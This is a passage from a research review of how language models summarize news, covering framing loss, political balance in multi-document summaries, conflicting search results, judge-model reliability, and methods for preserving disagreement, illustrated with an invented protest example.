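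Summaries can easily lose moral judgements in the same way. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) found that keeping an article's moral words in the summary helped preserve the article's moral framing without making the summary worse. Its human evaluators also noted the risk that a summary might add moral framing to passages that had none.

### Rewriting to remove a frame

If models drew all news towards neutral language, we would expect them to be good at removing a slant on request. Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, tested this on three recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-Plus and Kimi-K2.6. Another model, GLM-5.2, wrote nine slanted versions of each of 60 news articles, 540 in all, without changing the facts. Some versions used loaded words. Others changed which person or group was the subject of a sentence, or moved certain facts to a more prominent place. GLM-5.2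 recorded every change, so Liu could count how many the other models undid.

Each model first described any slant it found and then rewrote the article with as little framing as possible. The rewrites scored about 0.84 out of 1 for keeping the facts, but they undid only 4.4 to 6.8 percent of the recorded changes. Even when a model had correctly identified the type of slant and whether it was favorable, it undid only 7.1 percent. Changes of order were the hardest to reverse, with only 1.2 to 3.8 percent undone. In the protest example, if an editor had moved the mention of damaged shops from the last sentence to the first, the neutral rewrite would probably still open with it.

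The two tasks differ, which may explain why this seems to contradict center-collapse. The rewrites were full articles of about 200 words, so a loaded word disappeared only if the model replaced it. Cutting a long article to 75 words removes most of its loaded language anyway. A summary can therefore look more neutral than its source even if the model recognized no slant, and it can still keep the source's choice of what comes first. The browser audit *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) also found less ideological slant in summaries than in the source articles, which fits this explanation.

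Findings differ on whether models mostly add frames or remove them, partly because the studies measure different things. The best evidence for adding comes from Pastorino and Moosavi and from Vijay and colleagues, but neither group compared the frames in the summaries with those in the source articles. Alessa and colleagues did compare the tone of summaries and articles, and found slightly more shifts towards neutral than away from it. The evidence for removing political slant comes from newer models, so part of the difference in findings may reflect changes in how companies train them. Testing that would require old and new models to summarize the same articles.

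### Models as judges

Apart from the 320 expert labels, nearly all the framing results above depend on software that labels text. Pastorino and colleagues found that such labels can be unstable. They asked GPT-4 and other models whether each of 2,594 headlines about gun violence was framed. GPT-4's F1 score, which penalizes both missed frames and false alarms, fell from 65.0 to 47.4 when the researchers reworded the question. Rewording lowered the score less, from 65.4 to 57.0, when the prompt included a definition of framing.

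GPT-4 also tended to mistake emotional language for framing. It labeled a headline about the growing list of people killed in mass shootings as framed, while the human coders and two other models labeled it unframed. A judge model with this tendency would count sad news as framed, and might inflate the framing rates for subjects such as war and crime.

The judges did worst on headlines that people also find hard to classify. GPT-4 scored 75.8 on 134 headlines with a clear answer, but only 3.6 on 134 that Pastorino and colleagues considered contested. They thought some of the original human labels were wrong, which would explain part of the low score. All three models gave the same answer on 47 percent of the contested headlines, usually one that differed from the human label. When this happens, the human coders may have made a mistake or the models may share a bias, and we can't tell which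 from the models' agreement alone. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) found that human coders were the most reliable at detecting frames and that models were weak on the same complex frames that people find hard.

Entman warned that correctly labeling a frame doesn't show that it influenced anyone. Alessa and colleagues refer in their title to content that "induces" bias in users, but they leave testing this on users to future work. Models are also poor at predicting how framing affects readers. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), models rewrote ten opinion headlines from the left-leaning broadcaster MSNBC to make them less partisan, and overestimated how well their changes would work on readers.

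### Laboratory summaries and products

An XSum summary is one sentence long, so it may have room for a cause or a judgement but seldom for both. A writer who must choose between "Police charged a crowd" and "Protesters threw bottles" will change the frame of most articles that report both. An AI assistant's answer can run to several paragraphs, which leaves room for both claims and their attribution. Rates from one-sentence summaries could therefore overstate how much of an article's framing a longer answer would lose. They could also understate how much framing it would add, since a longer text has more room for evaluative words that the source never used.

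Many of the models are also old. The 27 models in *Frame In, Frame Out* range from GPT-2 and BART (both 2019) to GPT-4 and a Claude model. Kennedy and colleagues used the most recent summarizers, but even their commercial models date from 2025. Liu tested three models that are newer still, but they rewrote articles instead of summarizing them. The older results are useful mainly for showing which kinds of change to look for, and their percentages are poor estimates of what a current assistant does to an article.

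## Laboratory tests with several articles that disagree

A model that summarizes one article can lose or change the article's frame. When it summarizes several articles that disagree, it can also leave out one side, blur the differences, or attribute one source's claim to another. Some researchers test for these faults by giving a model several news reports about one event. Others ask it a question and give it search results that contradict each other. Both kinds of test use a fixed set of documents, so a failed search can't explain a poor result.

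### Neutral roundups and differing answers

Early work tried to take the slant out of conflicting reports. In *NeuS*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) collected 3,564 sets of articles from the rating service AllSides. Each set has three reports on one event, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning American outlet, and a neutral summary by an AllSides expert. The model has to write a similar summary from the three reports.

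Lee and colleagues scored the results using a list of English words that people had rated for pleasantness and emotional intensity. Their measure skips every word that the expert also used, then adds up the intensity of the remaining words that are clearly pleasant or unpleasant. The word "riot" therefore counts against a summary only if the expert did not use it. Judges from outside the United States compared 50 pairs of summaries, and the measure matched their choice of the more biased summary in 80 percent of cases.

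The source articles scored 10.40. Summaries from a model trained on single news articles scored 3.32, but those from two models trained to summarize several articles at once scored 7.51 and 8.61, probably in part because these models made things up. When one source reported that President Trump had called a BuzzFeed story "phony", a multi-article model invented tweets attacking the "fake news media". Length may also explain some of the gap. The measure doesn't divide by the number of words, so a longer summary scores worse even if its language is no stronger.

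Lee and colleagues also trained their own model for the task, and it scored 2.53. One of its sample summaries is calmly worded but contains a factual error. The left-leaning article reported that Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee had sent document requests to 81 people and organizations, but the summary attributes the requests to the House Select Committee on Intelligence.

*NeuS* treats disagreement as something to remove, whereas *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could report it. Its dataset, DiverseSumm, contains 245 news stories, mostly from March 2023, with ten articles on each. GPT-3.5 wrote questions that the articles answer in different ways, other software grouped answers with the same meaning, and people checked the results. On average, each story has 2.49 questions and each question has 3.41 distinct answers.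 A summary's coverage is the share of these answers that it includes.

Human evaluators judged 95.6 percent of the sentences in GPT-4's summaries faithful to the articles, but the summaries covered only 36.6 percent of the articles' differing answers. A version of GPT-3.5 did about as well, with 98.4 percent of its sentences faithful and 35.7 percent coverage. Two small open models covered 30.0 and 13.4 percent. GPT-4 may have missed some answers because the researchers gave it only five selected sentences per article, since ten full articles were too long for it to read at once.

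The models covered an answer more often when many of the articles gave it. If nine reports repeat a police account and one quotes a witness who disputes it, a summary is more likely to leave out the witness's account. Models also did better on "why" and "where" questions than on "how" and "what" questions, which more often require the model to connect several events.

Differing answers in DiverseSumm don't always conflict. One question asks why some people welcome a slowdown in AI development, and the answers include misuse by bad actors and the need for safety limits. The same person could give both reasons. A coverage score therefore doesn't show how a model handles a contradiction, such as one article reporting 3 injured and another reporting 11. The questions also cover few of the differences between articles. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document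 Summaries* (2025) reports that 78.3 percent of the stories have three or fewer questions, which leaves some articles without any questions. The paper therefore introduces a larger version with 100 generated questions per story.

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu and colleagues had five newer models summarize the DiverseSumm stories in spring 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. They prompted the models to report both versions of any important conflicting detail and to attribute each one. Software then broke the summaries into small claims and checked them against the articles. On a scale where 1 means every claim had support, the models scored between 0.737 and 0.763, and human summaries scored 0.816. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-4's 95.6 percent, which came from people judging whole sentences.

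DiverseSumm's original references are questions and answers, not written summaries, so the clearest comparison between human and model summaries comes from 24 stories for which people wrote new summaries without AI tools. On a five-point scale, raters scored the human summaries 0.44 points above the models' average for informativeness and 0.38 points above it for faithfulness, but found the models' summaries slightly more coherent. The models were told to attribute conflicting details, but the study didn't measure how many of the differing answers they covered, so it doesn't show whether newer models have improved on GPT-4's 37 percent.

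### Measuring political balance

*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tests whether summaries represent outlets of different political leanings fairly. Its collection, FairNews, contains 742 full articles about 181 events. Most events have three or four articles. Software grouped articles that appeared within three days of each other and shared distinctive words. The researchers gave each article its publisher's AllSides rating, simplified to left, center or right. They kept only events that outlets of all three leanings had covered and whose articles totaled less than 5,000 words. They merged overlapping groups, and one of the researchers checked 30 events by hand.

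Thirteen open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families then summarized each event. They ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The basic prompt was a request for a comprehensive summary combining information from the documents. It didn't mention disagreement, so a model that merged the accounts was arguably following instructions.

Software scored the summaries on five measures.

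| Measure | What the software calculates | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentences | Share of the summary's sentences with neutral sentiment | 1 |
| Equality gap | Largest minus smallest share of sentences labeled left, center or right | 0 |
| Ratio distance | Distance between the political split of the sources and that of the whole summary | 0 |
| Names kept | Share of the names in the sources that appear in the summary | 1 |
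| Sentiment distance | Change in sentiment towards the two most frequent names | 0 |

Both distances are Wasserstein distances, which measure the least effort needed to turn one split into another, where effort is the amount of weight moved multiplied by how far it moves. The paper's worked examples fit a scale on which left and right each lie one unit from center. In one example, evenly split sources lead to a summary that is 15 percent left, 20 percent center and 65 percent right. About 18 points of weight move two units from left to right, and about 13 points move one unit from center to right, which gives the reported distance of 0.50.

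The four outlets covering the invented protest split 1/2 left, 1/4 center and 1/4 right. Suppose a summary of their reports splits 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The equality gap is 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2. Compared with the sources, 1/12 of the weight moves one unit from center to left and 1/12 moves two units from right to left, so the ratio distance is 1/12 + 2/12 = 1/4. The next table compares this summary with two others.

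| Summary | Left | Center | Right | Equality gap | Ratio distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans further left than the sources | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Matches the sources | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Gives each leaning equal space | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 |

The summary that exaggerates the left-leaning majority and the one that gives each leaning equal space have the same ratio distance, because the measure records how far a summary is from its sources but not in which direction. The table also shows two ideas of fairness that conflict whenever the sources are unbalanced. Matching the sources gives more space to whichever side has more outlets in the collection, while dividing space equally between the sides can give a single outlet as much room as ten others.

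A summary can get a perfect score on all five measures and still be wrong. Suppose a model reads only the reports from outlets A, C and D, so the sources are evenly split, and the only name in the reports is the city, Eastport. The model writes: "Officers charged a crowd in Eastport. Each side blames the other for the clash. Police said 11 people were injured after protesters threw bottles." If the software rates every sentence neutral, labels the three sentences left, center and right in turn, and finds an even split in the whole text, the equality gap and both distances are 0, and the other two scores are 1.

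But the figure of 11 came from the hospital, not the police. None of the five measures checks who made a claim, and the count of names excludes numbers by design. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi reported a separate score for factual consistency, which might catch the error, but it isn't one of their fairness measures. They say a good result on those measures is necessary but not sufficient for fairness.

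Two of the measures can also conflict. Suppose the software treats the police as a named organization, and half the mentions of them in the sources are negative and half are neutral. A summary with only neutral sentences gets the best score for neutrality, but its sentiment distance is 1/2 because half the weight has moved one unit from negative to neutral. A summary that keeps the criticism has a sentiment distance of 0, but some of its sentences are not neutral. This is the same dispute over neutral wording, and averaging the two scores wouldn't settle it.

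### Mid-sized models and missing centrists

The study's title refers to its main finding, that the largest model in a family was often not the fairest. The table compares a medium-sized model from each family with the largest one, using averages over four runs. Higher scores are better for neutral sentences and names kept, and lower scores are better for the other three measures.

| Model | Neutral sentences | Equality gap | Ratio distance | Names kept | Sentiment distance |
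|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.489 | 0.481 | 0.540 | 0.103 | 0.287 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.452 | 0.578 | 0.517 | 0.091 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.441 | 0.590 | 0.413 | 0.082 | 0.287 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.417 | 0.613 | 0.420 | 0.067 | 0.309 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.411 | 0.553 | 0.470 | 0.093 | 0.282 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.533 | 0.496 | 0.589 | 0.080 | 0.297 |

The medium-sized model did better than the largest one in the same family on all five measures for Llama, four for Gemma and three for Qwen. Many of the differences are small, and the largest Qwen model had both the most neutral sentences and the worst ratio distance of all 13 models. The results are good evidence that size alone doesn't produce balance, but weaker evidence for choosing a medium-sized model, since the choice depends on which measure matters most.

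Huang, Maab and Yamagishi also gave the models equal numbers of left, center and right articles. An even summary would be about 33 percent centrist, but the models' summaries were only 4.1 to 22.3 percent centrist. The right-leaning share was above a third for every model, ranging from 37.5 to 65.6 percent, while the left-leaning share ranged from 25.1 percent for the largest Gemma model to 54.1 percent for the smallest Qwen model. The researchers suggest that the models' training data or the task of summarizing may reduce the centrist share.

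The way they measured the political splits may also explain part of this result. The sources' split comes from publishers' ratings, but the summary's split comes from a classifier trained to recognize the politics of news articles. If that classifier seldom chooses "center", even a summary copied word for word from the sources would seem to underrepresent centrist outlets. Kennedy and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with summaries collapsing towards the center, but their judge model chose "center" too often, which may have contributed to that result. Running the FairNews classifier on the source articles as well would show how much of the apparent underrepresentation is real.

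A publisher's rating is also only a rough guide to its individual articles. A left-leaning newspaper may run a plain account of a court hearing, and its opinion pages may carry a conservative columnist, but FairNews would label both articles "left". One of the research paper's examples of left-leaning content is a sentence about a Democratic congressman introducing a bill to deter Trump from pardoning people in the Russia investigation. A right-leaning outlet could print the same sentence, so a label like this may reflect whose actions a sentence describes more than how the outlet judges them.

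The models are also a poor guide to current products. The newest of the three families dates from 2025, and the researchers could not afford to test commercial models such as GPT and Claude. Each model read the articles it was given, without searching, and wrote at most 512 tokens, or about 400 words.

### Prompts and judges

Instructions to be fair had mixed effects. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi tried four prompts on the medium-sized models. One was an instruction to avoid political bias and balance the perspectives, and another gave the model the role of an unbiased summarizer. A structured prompt listed specific steps, such as identifying each side's view and acknowledging one-sided articles. The fourth prompt gave each article's publisher and political leaning, with an instruction to represent every article in proportion.

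The structured prompt gave the most consistent improvement, while the effects of the other prompts depended on the model and the measure. All three models kept fewer names when told to be fair, perhaps because they wrote more about the main opposing sides and less about everyone else. For example, a summary of the protest that balances police against demonstrators might leave out the city's inquiry. Sentiment towards named people and organizations barely changed under any of the prompts.

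Naming the publishers produced the largest gains in neutral sentences, but it also caused the largest drop in the summaries' overlap with the sources' wording. The overlap score for the medium-sized Gemma model fell from 0.374 to 0.342. The reported scores for the Llama and Qwen models all fell by 0.037 or 0.038, regardless of model size or article order. Declines across separate runs would normally vary more than this, so other researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on the size of the loss. The prompt also asked the models to preserve each article's sentiment while using a neutral tone, so the instructions already put overlap and neutrality in tension.

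The researchers then had the largest model in each family judge which of its family's summaries was fairest. It compared them two at a time, and the overall winner became the final summary. With Gemma, this brought the political split closer to that of the sources but made most of the other scores worse. Llama's equality gap improved while its other scores stayed about the same, and Qwen's results hardly changed. The judge's instructions asked for both comparable space for all viewpoints and the same balance as the sources, which is impossible when the sources are unbalanced, as the protest example shows.

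Judges that compare two summaries can also be inconsistent. When Huang, Laban and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare summaries of the DiverseSumm stories, only 60 percent of its verdicts about coverage stayed the same after they swapped the order of the two summaries. It tended to choose whichever summary came second. The FairNews researchers shuffled the order to limit this problem. Shuffling keeps one model from having a constant advantage, but it doesn't make individual verdicts reliable.

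### Contradictory search results

AI assistants usually answer questions from search results, so tests that supply contradictory search results are closer to how people use these products. Cattan and colleagues introduced their scheme of conflict types with CONFLICTS, a benchmark of 458 questions with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Two annotators with linguistic training labeled the type of conflict in each set of results and resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the labels.

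The results agreed for 161 questions. They were complementary for 115, gave conflicting opinions or research findings for another 115, and included outdated information for 62. Only five cases involved misinformation, perhaps because search engines already rank unreliable pages lower. Cattan and colleagues picked questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so these counts don't show how often conflicts occur in ordinary searches.

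The models mishandled the conflict in many of their answers, and conflicting opinions seem to have been especially hard. In one set of results, only 36.2 percent of answers to questions with conflicting opinions presented the debate neutrally, as the scheme requires. A prompt that had the model work out the type of conflict before answering raised the share to 73.3 percent, so the model could often report a dispute neutrally but didn't do so by default.

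The benchmark scores whether an answer met the requirement, so a failure could mean that the model picked one side or blended both. In the protest example, "Protesters started the violence" and "Violence broke out" would both fail, although the first is one-sided selection and the second is flattening. The benchmark therefore shows that models often fail to report a conflict, but not which fault is more common.

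Models sometimes fail because they misunderstand why the sources differ. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) tested this skill separately on 406 of the CONFLICTS questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the type of conflict correctly in 61.3 percent of cases, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash in 70.0 percent. Letting the newer model reason for longer lowered its score to 66.7 percent. The study also tested 11 decision models, which choose among fixed options instead of writing text. They scored between 50.0 and 67.0 percent and cost much less to run.

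In one of the study's failed experiments, the researchers replaced the single question about the type of conflict with a series of yes-or-no questions, including whether all the differing answers could be correct. A decision model called Jev 1.13 then wrongly labeled 89 of 102 conflicts of opinion as complementary. The scheme has assistants combine complementary information, so an assistant that acted on these labels would blend opposing views while following its instructions correctly.

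The pages' publication dates also had no measurable effect on the decision models' answers. A model that ignores dates can mistake an earlier death toll for a conflicting claim, unless the text contains clues about timing.

Other researchers plant contradictions in documents instead of looking for natural ones. For *ConflictRAG*, GPT-4o rewrote material from an existing set of questions to produce 500 test cases, 375 of which contained a factual, temporal or opinion conflict. People checked 100 cases and found that the intended change had worked in 91 percent. With planted conflicts, researchers know exactly what changed, but the conflicts may be simpler than real ones, because two newspapers that disagree about a protest rarely differ in only one fact.

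One baseline in *ConflictRAG* answers from the top-ranked passage alone. Such a system doesn't compare sources, so its answer can be completely faithful to that passage and still leave out a conflict with other sources. If the police statement ranks first, the answer will say that 3 people were injured and omit the hospital's count of 11.

*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) observes that most research on conflicting documents is about detecting or classifying the conflict. But a model can detect that two reports disagree and still omit the disagreement from its summary. A fuller test for news would check whether the summary includes each side's claim and credits it to the right source.

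### The order of the articles

If models favor whichever article comes first, a search engine's ranking could determine whose version leads the summary. The FairNews researchers tested for this by running every model with the articles in random order, and then with a left, center or right article first. They compared the random order with each of the other three orders on five measures for 13 models, or 195 comparisons. None showed a statistically significant difference, and the average effect was very small.

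This result is weaker evidence against an effect of order than it looks. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about ten significant results in 195 independent tests. The comparisons overlap, so the expected number is less certain, but finding none suggests the tests weren't very sensitive. The tests may have treated the runs as separate samples instead of comparing runs on the same event, which would let differences between events hide a small effect of order.

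The measures would also not detect a change in which side a summary favors, which is the effect that matters most here. Suppose a summary is 60 percent left, 20 percent center and 20 percent right when a left-leaning article comes first, and 20 percent left, 20 percent center and 60 percent right when a right-leaning one does. The equality gap is 0.4 in both cases, and if the sources are evenly split, the ratio distance is also the same. FairNews therefore shows that order had little effect on how unbalanced the summaries were, but leaves open whether it affected which side they favored.

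Huang, Laban and colleagues found that the more faithful models took more from the first and last of the ten articles in each DiverseSumm story than from those in the middle. The less faithful models showed no clear pattern. The researchers measured this by having GPT-4 rate how well each summary matched each article, but ratings of this kind correlated at only about 0.21 with human judgments of faithfulness. The pattern is plausible, but these ratings are a weak basis for estimating its size.

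The two studies may not conflict. A set of three or four articles, as in most FairNews events, has far fewer middle articles for a model to neglect than a set of ten. How a model receives the documents may also matter. The order effects that Xiao and Yu found largely disappeared when models received all the evidence at the start, as the summarizers in FairNews did.

*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* found that some decision models were much more sensitive than others to the order of the search results, so a finding that one assistant is or isn't sensitive to order may not hold for another. A more direct test would give a model the four protest reports twice, once with outlet A first and once with outlet D first, and record whether the summary blames the police or the protesters for starting the violence.

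## Methods for keeping disagreement in a summary

A model that is asked once to summarize four reports has to decide what to include and how to word it in one step. Most methods for keeping disagreement separate these decisions by having software select the claims or positions before the model writes. Others leave both decisions to the model but give it more detailed instructions. The methods also differ in whether they try to pass on each source's frame or remove it.

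### Selecting varied points

*Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* describes a three-step method. A model breaks each article into one-sentence key points that make sense on their own. A statistical procedure called a determinantal point process then selects a varied set of points from all the articles, and the model writes these up as a summary.

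The procedure starts from a table of how similar the points are to each other. For two points with similarity s, the table looks like this:

| | Point 1 | Point 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 1 | s |
| Point 2 | s | 1 |

The software gives each possible selection a weight equal to the determinant of its part of the table. Selecting both points has a weight of 1 × 1 − s × s, or 1 − s². Selecting either point alone, or neither, has a weight of 1. The software then draws one selection at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

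Suppose the key points from outlets A and B both give the hospital's count of 11 injured in almost the same words, so that s is 0.9. The chance of selecting both is about 6 percent (a weight of 0.19 out of a total of 3.19). If the two points are instead the hospital's count and D's damaged shops, s might be 0.1, and the chance rises to about 25 percent (0.99 out of 3.99). If each point is drawn as an arrow of length 1, similar points are arrows in nearly the same direction. They form a parallelogram with a small area, and the determinant is the square of that area.

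The researchers tested the method on the DiverseSumm news stories and used GPT-4o to check how many of the questions each summary answered correctly. The table gives the percentages for the original questions.

| Model | Single prompt | All key points | Points chosen by GPT-4o | Points chosen by the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33.2 | 34.7 | 43.7 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 55.2 | 54.4 | 57.5 | 58.1 |
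| Claude 3 Sonnet | 47.8 | 56.8 | 53.7 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.3 | 34.6 | 33.8 | 36.5 |

The full method beat a single prompt for all four models, but by only about 3 percentage points for GPT-4o, which scored highest with a single prompt. For Claude and Llama, most of the gain came from turning the articles into key points, before any selection. Selection mattered more on the larger set of 100 questions per story, where Claude scored 41.1 percent when it wrote from all the key points and 54.7 percent when it wrote from the selected ones.

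With a single prompt, GPT-4o favored the first articles in the set and Llama favored the last. Selecting points made coverage more even by reducing both tendencies. The summaries didn't get significantly longer, except perhaps for Claude, whose lengths varied between methods. But they were already long, at about 930 words for GPT-4o. An AI search summary has to be much shorter, and extracting points from every article adds time and expense.

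The similarity measure is a weak point when news reports conflict. "Police said 3 people were injured" and "The hospital said 11 people were injured" share most of their words, so the software may rate them as similar and tend to drop one. The researchers did not test contradictions separately. They also did not prompt the model to record which outlet made each point when extracting and rewriting points, so a summary could include "The force was excessive" without attributing it to outlet A.

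The researchers acknowledge that they selected points purely for variety and ignored how reliable each article was. A false claim that only one outlet makes is more likely to be selected because it differs from the other points.

A second version of the method also weights points by their relevance to what the user wants to know. This raised GPT-4o's coverage of relevant questions from 66.1 to 69.7 percent. In news summaries, this weighting could bring back one-sided selection. If someone asks about police violence at the protest, points about the police charge will probably count as more relevant than points about thrown bottles.

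### Merging positions by a rule

In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) have software settle each disagreement before the model writes the summary. They use belief merging, an approach from logic for combining sources that contradict each other. They tested it on short film reviews instead of news, using 914 films from Rotten Tomatoes with an average of 94 reviews each.

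A model first scores each review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) on up to seven aspects of the film, such as plot, script and pacing. The software then considers all 2⁷ = 128 possible overall verdicts, each of which gives every aspect either a 0 or a 1. It adds up each verdict's differences from all the critics' scores and keeps the verdict with the smallest total. If several verdicts tie, it averages them. A model then turns the result into a sentence for each aspect and combines the sentences into a short summary.

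The same rule could be applied to a yes-or-no question about the protest, such as whether the police used excessive force. Suppose A and B answer yes, D answers no, and C takes no position, so the software ignores it. The answer "yes" has a total distance of 1 because it differs only from D's answer, while "no" has a total distance of 2 because it differs from A's and B's. The merged answer is therefore "yes", which leaves out D's view.

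With yes-or-no scores, Aghaebe and colleagues' rule amounts to a majority vote on each aspect because the distances add up across aspects, though they present it as an alternative to majority voting. Scores between 0 and 1 allow a strongly held minority view to win. If two critics give the script 0.6 and a third gives it 0.1, a positive verdict has a distance of 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.7 and a negative one has a distance of 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.3. The negative verdict wins because its distance is smaller, so the summary omits the majority's view instead of the minority's. Only an exact tie leaves an aspect undecided, and the prompt that turns verdicts into sentences explains only the values 0 and 1.

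The resulting summaries sound balanced because they contrast one aspect with another. For the film *The Words*, a small Llama model's summary praised the performances and visuals and criticized the plot, script and pacing, but didn't mention that critics disagreed about any of these. Qwen3-14B's summary, generated directly from the reviews, did at least mention that some critics appreciated the film's ambition.

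GPT-4.1 scored each summary from 0 to 10 on how well it expressed disagreement. The table compares belief merging with a prompt that gives the model all the reviews and asks it to combine them.

| Model | All reviews in one prompt | Belief merging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

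Belief merging helped the weakest models most, partly because they often failed at the task without it. For example, both Llama models had produced programming instructions instead of a summary for *The Words*. GPT-5 did worse with belief merging, probably because it could already report both majority and minority views when given the reviews directly.

The scores may also be too generous. The judge's instructions describe contrast as critics disagreeing about the same aspect, which a merged verdict can rarely express. Scores above 6 suggest that the judge also credited contrasts between aspects. The researchers inspected summaries of 50 films themselves and found the same pattern as in the scores, but they had chosen films whose scores clearly differed.

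To apply the rule to news, someone would also have to choose the questions in advance, and a dispute over whether a count is 3 or 11 has no yes-or-no answer.

### Mapping events

Lei and Huang (2025) aim for a neutral summary in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*. Their software maps the events in a set of articles to help the model better detect each outlet's slant and leave it out.

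One program finds the words that describe events, and another labels any moral judgement attached to them, such as care, harm or fairness. A third links events within each article that are related by time or cause, events that are part of other events, and repeated mentions of the same event. The last step links mentions of the same event across articles. Lei and Huang call the result an event relation graph, and it shows which events several outlets report and which only one reports. In the protest example, the injuries would link all four articles, while the damaged shops would appear only in outlet D's part of the graph.

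The model receives the map both as a pair of text tables listing the events and their links and as a numerical version that training adjusts. Lei and Huang trained two older models, Llama 2 7B and LED, to write summaries like those by AllSides experts in the *NeuS* collection. With the map, Llama 2's score for emotional language fell from 2.81 to 2.46. A classifier's estimated probability that its summaries were left- or right-leaning also fell slightly, from 30.3 to 27.9 percent.

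The same estimate fell much more for GPT-3.5, from 77.3 to 32.4 percent, when the model used the map idea through a prompt, without training. Most of that drop probably came from the prompt's example of a neutral summary, since showing the model one such example lowered the estimate to 44.3 percent on its own.

The map's more valuable benefit may be that it reduces invented details. When two graduate students rated summaries of 50 sets of articles, Llama 2's score for avoiding inventions rose from 68.4 to 84.2 out of 100 with the map. The score rose even though parts of the map were unreliable. The program that labels moral judgements scored 41 out of 100, and the one that finds causes scored 56.

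One of Lei and Huang's examples, coverage of the 2017 court dispute over President Trump's travel ban, shows what a neutral summary leaves out. The right-leaning article reported Vice President Pence's promise to use "all legal means" to protect Americans. The left-leaning article described Trump as challenging the constitutional checks on his power, and the centrist article reported that a court had refused to restore the ban.

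Without the map, Llama 2 repeated the left-leaning article's point about constitutional checks as fact and left out Pence. With the map, it reported only that a court had blocked the ban and denied the administration's request to restore it. Lei and Huang count this as a success, and it did correct the one-sided selection. But the new summary leaves out both sides' framing, so readers can't learn from it what each side thought was at stake.

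Lei and Huang trained their models on neutral summaries, so the models learned to leave the frames out. A model could instead use the map to attribute each frame, because the map marks which events only one outlet mentions and which ones carry a moral judgement.

### Asking for both versions

The simplest method is to tell the model to report the disagreement. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu and colleagues' prompt for news tells the model to act as an experienced news editor. The model must start with the facts that the articles share, then add details, quotations and interpretations that appear in only some of them. When sources conflict on an important fact, it must give both versions with brief attribution instead of silently adopting the one that most articles repeat. It must also attribute every contested or interpretive claim and add no judgements of its own.

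A model that followed these instructions would report both injury counts from the protest and attribute "excessive force" to outlet A and "riot" to outlet D. The instruction about repeated claims also helps keep in the summary minority accounts that a majority rule would drop.

Direct evidence for this prompt is limited. Liu and colleagues compared their detailed prompts with a single sentence asking for a summary, using 24 examples from each of five collections, only one of which is news. Raters preferred human summaries to the models' for informativeness in 75 percent of comparisons with the short prompt and 71 percent with the detailed ones. For faithfulness, the figure fell from 74 to 68 percent. The detailed prompts therefore seem to help a little, but these percentages combine news with novels, scientific texts and laws, and they don't measure how often the models reported both sides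 of a conflict.

Cattan and colleagues provide better evidence. In their tests with contradictory search results, a prompt about the type of conflict doubled the share of opinion disputes that a model presented neutrally. Similarly, in the FairNews tests, a prompt listing specific steps worked more consistently than a general request to avoid bias.

Liu and colleagues also had models check and revise their own drafts. This reduced how often human summaries were preferred for faithfulness from 68 to 64 percent. The researchers suggest that models tend to drop content they treat as uncertain when they revise. In a news dispute, that content may be the claim the sources disagree about. If sources gave different injury counts, for example, a model that deleted both would make its summary easier to verify but hide the disagreement.

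Attribution can also be superficial. *Attributable by Construction* (2026), which links claims in a summary to passages in the sources, checks for this by adding a passage from a second document to every citation, whether or not it supports the claim. This measures how well a system can score for citing several sources without comparing them. A protest summary with four links after every sentence could score well and still leave readers unsure who counted 11 injured.

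### Writing a summary for each side

*AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) presents a system that writes a separate summary for each side before combining them. It uses Reddit discussions instead of news reports. GPT-4o identifies the topics in a discussion, lists opinions that agree or disagree with a statement, and summarizes each group. It then merges the two summaries, with instructions to represent both sides equally, use neutral language and include evidence from both.

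Users can compare the one-sided summaries with the merged one to see what merging removed. But the system assumes a dispute has exactly two sides. In the protest example, "police started it" and "protesters started it" would fit, but outlet C's report that each side blames the other belongs in neither group.

The opinions also may not come from the discussion. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4o generate six opinions for each statement and measured how much the reasons differed in meaning. The system scored higher on this measure than the models in an earlier study, but a model can earn a high score by inventing varied opinions, which would be a serious fault in a news summary.

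Ghosh and colleagues scored the summaries for fluency with Grammarly, a writing checker.

| Summary | Fluency score |
|---|---|
| Agreeing side | 90.2 |
| Disagreeing side | 93.5 |
| Both, one after the other | 88.1 |
| Merged | 85.7 |

The margins of error are 3 to 5 points, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Still, the scores are no reason to prefer a merged text to two short summaries, one after the other. The researchers also describe using a model to judge whether the summaries were faithful and covered the different views, but report no scores from it.

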